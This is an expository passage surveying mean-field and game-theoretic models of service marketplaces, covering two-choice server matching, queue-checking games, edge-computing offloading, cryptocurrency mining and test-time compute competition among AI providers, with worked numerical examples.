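To send every job to an idle server, a platform needs constant information about every server. Narasimha, Nomula and colleagues, in *The Power of Two in Large Service-Marketplaces*, study a simpler rule in which the platform shows each customer two servers chosen at random. If both are busy, the customer leaves. If one is idle, the customer buys if the job is worth more than that server's price. If both are idle, the customer considers only the cheaper one.

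Jobs arrive at a rate of λ per server and take one unit of time on average. Let z be the share of servers that are busy, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a customer buys when one or both of the servers are idle. In a large market the states of the two servers are almost independent, so a job finds exactly one idle server with probability 2z(1 − z) and two with probability (1 − z)². Jobs finish at a rate of z per server, since only busy servers complete them. In the long run, jobs must start as fast as they finish:

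z = λ(1 − z)[2p₁z + p₂(1 − z)].

This equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and the market approaches it from any starting point.

Job values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each server draws its prices at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/d, so a higher *price parameter* d means lower prices. This gives p₁ = d/(1 + d) and p₂ = 2d/(1 + 2d). If λ and d are both 1, then p₁ = 1/2, p₂ = 2/3 and z is about 0.449. If each job had only one candidate server, the equation would be z = λ(1 − z)p₁, which gives z = 0.333.

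The second server therefore raises the number of completed jobs by 35 per cent. About 70 per cent of this gain comes from avoiding busy servers, since z would be 0.414 if p₂ were also 1/2. The rest comes from customers taking the lower of two prices. For the same reason, revenue per server rises by only 15 per cent, from 0.167 to 0.191.

### Finding the equilibrium price

A single server takes z and its rivals' parameter d as given and chooses its own parameter, d₀. When both servers are idle, a quote of P beats the rival's with probability 1 − G(P) = e^(−dP), where G is the CDF of rivals' prices. The server's revenue per unit of time is

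R(d₀) = [zq₁² + (1 − z)q₂²] / [d₀(1/(2λ) + zq₁ + (1 − z)q₂)],

where q₁ = d₀/(1 + d₀) is the chance of a sale when the other server is busy, and q₂ = d₀/(1 + d₀ + d) is the chance when it is idle. Lower prices win more jobs, but a server working on a cheap job misses better offers.

Narasimha and colleagues find the equilibrium numerically. For each d, they compute z and then find the d₀ that maximises R. The equilibrium is where d₀ = d. With λ = 1, a server whose rivals all use d = 1 does best with d₀ at about 0.73. The equilibrium value is 0.72, so the average quote is about 1.39. Customers pay only 0.49 on average, because they reject most of the high quotes. As demand rises, prices rise and the equilibrium value of d falls, to 0.51 for λ = 2 and 0.36 for λ = 4.

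The proof that an equilibrium exists limits d₀ to about 1.37 or less, which keeps the average quote above 0.73. This limit doesn't matter at λ = 1, but it would if almost every server were idle. The best response to d would then be 1 + d, so without the limit servers would undercut each other until prices approached zero.

A more serious restriction is that servers can choose only the mean of their random prices. Narasimha and colleagues use random prices because, if all its rivals charged the same fixed price, a server could win every contested job with a tiny price cut, and its revenue would jump, as payoffs did in the bidding queue. But many of the random prices are far too low or far too high. In the equilibrium for λ = 1, each server earns 0.202, while a server that switched to a fixed price of 1.1 would earn about 0.34. The result is therefore an equilibrium only if all servers must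 price randomly in this way.

### Competition compared with central control

The table compares four ways of running the market, using the paper's formulas. Coordinated prices are those that maximise the servers' joint revenue.

| Matching and pricing | Revenue, λ = 1 | Jobs served, λ = 1 | Revenue, λ = 5 | Jobs served, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random server, coordinated prices | 0.172 | 0.29 | 0.420 | 0.59 |
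| Two random servers, competing prices | 0.202 | 0.41 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Two random servers, coordinated prices | 0.205 | 0.37 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Central matching, coordinated prices | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 1.00 |

Competition reduces the servers' earnings very little. If the servers coordinated at λ = 1, they would raise their average quote from about 1.4 to 1.8, but they would earn only 1.5 per cent more and serve 9 per cent fewer jobs. At λ = 5, competition and coordination produce practically identical outcomes. Only 18 per cent of the customers who find an idle server in this busier market find two, so servers seldom compete directly.

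Random matching reduces earnings much more. Two random servers earn 19 per cent less than under central matching at λ = 1, and more than a third less at λ = 5. The paper concludes that its scheme performs nearly as well as a centralised one, which is true of pricing but not of matching in a busy market.

To test whether the procedure works for other distributions, Narasimha and colleagues simulated 100 servers at λ = 5 with Gaussian, beta and log-normal prices and values. They found an equilibrium in each case, with 42 or 43 per cent of servers busy instead of 69 per cent. They did not compare one server with two, so the tests do not measure how much the second server helps in those cases. All servers in the model are equally fast, and none can hold a queue.

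*Dynamic Inventory Management with Mean-Field Competition* (Donnelly and Li, 2022) models sellers who each have several units to sell before a deadline, as a data centre might have blocks of machine time for next week. A seller's rate of sales depends on their own price and on the average price of rivals who still have stock. For a single seller whose sales fall exponentially with price, at rate κ, the best price is 1/κ plus the value of keeping the unit to sell later. If κ = 1 and an unsold unit is worth 0.5, the best price is 1.5. With many sellers, the value of keeping a unit also depends on how the average price will change before the deadline.

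### How many queues to check

The two-server rule fixes how many options each customer sees, but in *The Supermarket Game* (Xu and Hajek, 2013) customers choose this number themselves. Each arriving customer checks L queues at random, joins the shortest, and incurs a cost for each queue checked and for the time until the job is finished. Jobs take one unit of time on average and arrive at a rate λ per server, where λ is now below 1.

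Let r(k) be the share of queues with at least k customers. If everyone checks L queues, then r(0) = 1 and

r(k) = λ r(k − 1)^L.

With λ = 0.9, a job takes 10 units of time on average if everyone picks one queue at random, but only 2.6 if everyone checks two. Checking a second queue saves a customer 4.7 units of time when few others do it, but only 0.7 when everyone does.

Suppose each check is as bad for a customer as waiting one unit of time. In equilibrium, about 68 per cent of customers check two queues and the rest check one, and each customer's waiting and checking together are equivalent to 4.87 units of waiting. If everyone checked two, the total would be 4.61. Customers check too little because they ignore how sending jobs to shorter queues balances the load and shortens waits for everyone. Xu and Hajek prove that, in the mean-field model, customers never check more in equilibrium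 than would be best for them as a group. A platform could therefore help by automatically checking two queues for each customer.

With a finite number of servers, checking by others still never harms customers who check only one queue, but it can harm those who check more. The extreme case is a system with two servers. If everyone else picks at random, a customer who checks both queues finishes in 1/(1 − λ²) units of time on average, the same as when both servers share a single line. If everyone checks both queues, the average is slightly longer, because one server sometimes stands idle while a customer waits for the other. The customer who was already checking both is worse off because the two queues are now nearly equal in length, so choosing the shorter one gains little. In a very large system, the queues a customer checks remain almost independent, so checking by others only helps, by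 shortening the queues.

The equilibrium is unique if λ is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. At very high loads there can be several equilibria. With λ = 0.999, up to 25 checks allowed and each check counted as 0.0148 units of time, Xu and Hajek find an equilibrium in which everyone checks 19 queues, another with 20, and so on up to 24. In this range, an extra check is more valuable when others check more, a complementarity like those discussed earlier.

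### Local servers that pass work to the cloud

Small servers may also need to decide how much work to do themselves. *Edge servers* are machines close to users, for example in mobile base stations, which can pass excess work to a distant data centre. Wang, Ye and Lui (2022), in *Decentralized Scheduling and Dynamic Pricing for Edge Computing*, let each server choose a local processing speed s and an offloading speed o. If the server's queue is q and the average queue is q̄, its cost per unit of time is

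as² + bo² + hq² + k(q − q̄)².

The first two terms are the costs of processing and offloading, the third penalises a long queue, and the last penalises a queue that differs from the average, q̄. With many servers, q̄ follows a predictable path, so a server needs to observe only its own queue. The best policy always divides work in the same proportion, which is five units processed locally for every four offloaded with the paper's values of a = 0.04 and b = 0.05. The last term pulls individual queues towards the average, but the solution for the average does not depend on k.

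One operator owns the servers and sets a uniform price for each period, such as a day or a week. A low price attracts work that may still be in the queue next period, so the operator balances current profit against growth in the average queue. Wang and colleagues prove that the error from replacing M servers with a continuum is at most of order 1/√M. In their simulations, the average queue differed visibly from the continuum model's prediction with 50 servers but hardly at all with 200.

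Their pricing method also earned more over 100 simulated periods than a constant price or one that maximised each period's profit separately, although its own price soon settled at a constant level. In the version with linear demand, the constant price used for comparison maximised revenue and ignored processing costs, so the test shows the benefit of including those costs more than the benefit of changing the price. The model also assumes that demand depends only on price. If delay deterred users, as in the congested service, the operator would have another reason to avoid long queues.

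Narasimha and colleagues cite *Distributed offloading in multi-access edge computing systems*, a 2026 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, among earlier mean-field studies that do not explicitly model servers competing for customers. Their own marketplace model adds this competition.

### Mining and the concentration of wealth

Cryptocurrency miners supply computing power to a network for a reward. In Bitcoin, they race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the public record. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however much computing power miners use. When one miner adds computing power, every other miner's chance of winning therefore falls.

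Li, Reppen and Sircar (2019), in *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining*, consider a miner who uses computing power α while M others use ᾱ on average. The miner receives rewards at the rate

Kα/(α + Mᾱ),

where K is the rate of rewards in the whole network. Each reward is worth r, and each unit of power costs c. Miners who do not mind risk spend a combined Kr(1 − 1/n) on electricity, where n = M + 1. This is the formula for n users sharing a machine in proportion to their payments, with Kr in place of the machine's value. But users of the machine pay a provider, whereas miners use up the electricity. With 1,000 miners, electricity consumes 99.9 per cent of the value of the rewards.

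Mining is also risky, because costs are steady and rewards are rare. Li and colleagues first assume that risk aversion does not depend on wealth (exponential utility), and find that all miners choose the same computing power. They then assume that richer miners tolerate larger risks (power utility), and find that richer miners use more computing power and earn more on average, while those below a certain wealth stop mining.

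In a numerical example with about 1,000 miners, initial wealth is normally distributed with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5. Over 90 units of time, the proportion of miners with wealth above 100 rises from about 2 to 18 per cent, and their share of profits rises from 4 to 41 per cent. Many others lose money until their wealth falls to about 77, then stop. Higher rewards strengthen this concentration. More miners weaken it by reducing profits, but also raise the wealth needed to participate, from about 75 with 1,000 miners to 90 with 10,000.

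Li and colleagues cite data showing that the balances of rich Bitcoin users grew faster than those of poor ones. This fits the prediction but does not show that attitudes to risk caused the difference. Many miners also join pools, which share rewards and so reduce the risk on which the result depends.

Cheap electricity can concentrate mining even when miners are equally wealthy. Suppose one miner's costs are a fraction k of everyone else's. Small miners expand until a unit of computing power earns just what it costs them. The low-cost miner, who has a share d of all computing power, also considers that expanding reduces the return on their existing power, and so stops when 1 − d = k. This is another form of the condition for a large buyer of a shared machine. A 10 per cent cost advantage therefore leads to about 10 per cent of the rewards. The share of profits is much larger, because small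 miners barely cover their costs. In the numerical model with power utility, a miner with a 25 per cent cost advantage receives 86 per cent of all profits.

### When only a few AI providers compete

In a market with only a few AI providers, every seller must be modelled separately, as the low-cost miner was. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies providers who choose how much *test-time compute* to use on each answer, for example by having a model reason for longer or by generating several answers and selecting one. Users pay for this computation, so a provider who charges a fixed percentage above its costs earns more per answer by using more.

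In the paper's introductory example, users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 and providers charge 25 per cent more than their costs. The table shows the results in dollars per answer.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's net gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low compute | 70% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| A, high compute | 90% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
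| B, low compute | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| B, high compute | 95% | 10.00 | 12.50 | −10.60 | 2.50 | −8.10 |

B can offer users a net gain of at most 0.38, so A attracts them with either mode and chooses high compute, which is more profitable. This reduces the total gain from 1.15 to 0.80. The outcome depends on one particular rival, which a model of the average provider leaves out. If a third provider could offer almost the same low-compute service as A, A would have to use low compute.

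Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such a game always has a pure-strategy equilibrium, and that providers reach one if they take turns making profitable changes. If users always choose the best offer, the provider able to offer the most value serves everyone. It uses as much compute as it can while still offering more value than any rival could. This amount does not, in general, maximise total welfare.

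They also simulated markets using measured accuracy and token counts from small open models, with assumed profit margins and values of accuracy. With nine providers answering school mathematics problems, equilibrium welfare was 16 per cent below the maximum that the providers' choices of compute could achieve. With three providers of reasoning models, the loss was only 0.6 per cent. The loss therefore depends heavily on which models compete, and these simulations do not measure it for the commercial market.

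As a remedy, they propose a *reverse second-price auction*, in which providers bid to serve a user's task. Each provider offers a quality and a price, and the platform chooses the offer with the highest net value, which is the value of its quality minus its price. The user pays the winner the value of its quality minus the runner-up's net value. As in the phone-app auction, providers do best by bidding honestly, so each bids its cost and chooses the compute level that maximises the value of its quality minus that cost.

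In the example, A offers low compute at 0.25 and B offers it at 0.50. A wins and receives 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90. The total gain rises to 1.15, but all the improvement goes to A. The user's net gain falls from 0.55 to 0.50 because the auction guarantees the user only as much as the runner-up offers.

Users did better under the auction in the simulations. With the nine providers, the winner generated 2 candidate answers per question, compared with 16 in the ordinary market. Users' net gain rose by 29 per cent and providers' profit fell by 28 per cent. With the three reasoning models, users' net gain rose by 2.8 per cent and profit tripled. Providers may resist the auction in some markets and welcome it in others. The platform must also be able to check quality, which is easier for code or mathematics than for open-ended advice, and it must prevent collusion, as in the priority auction.
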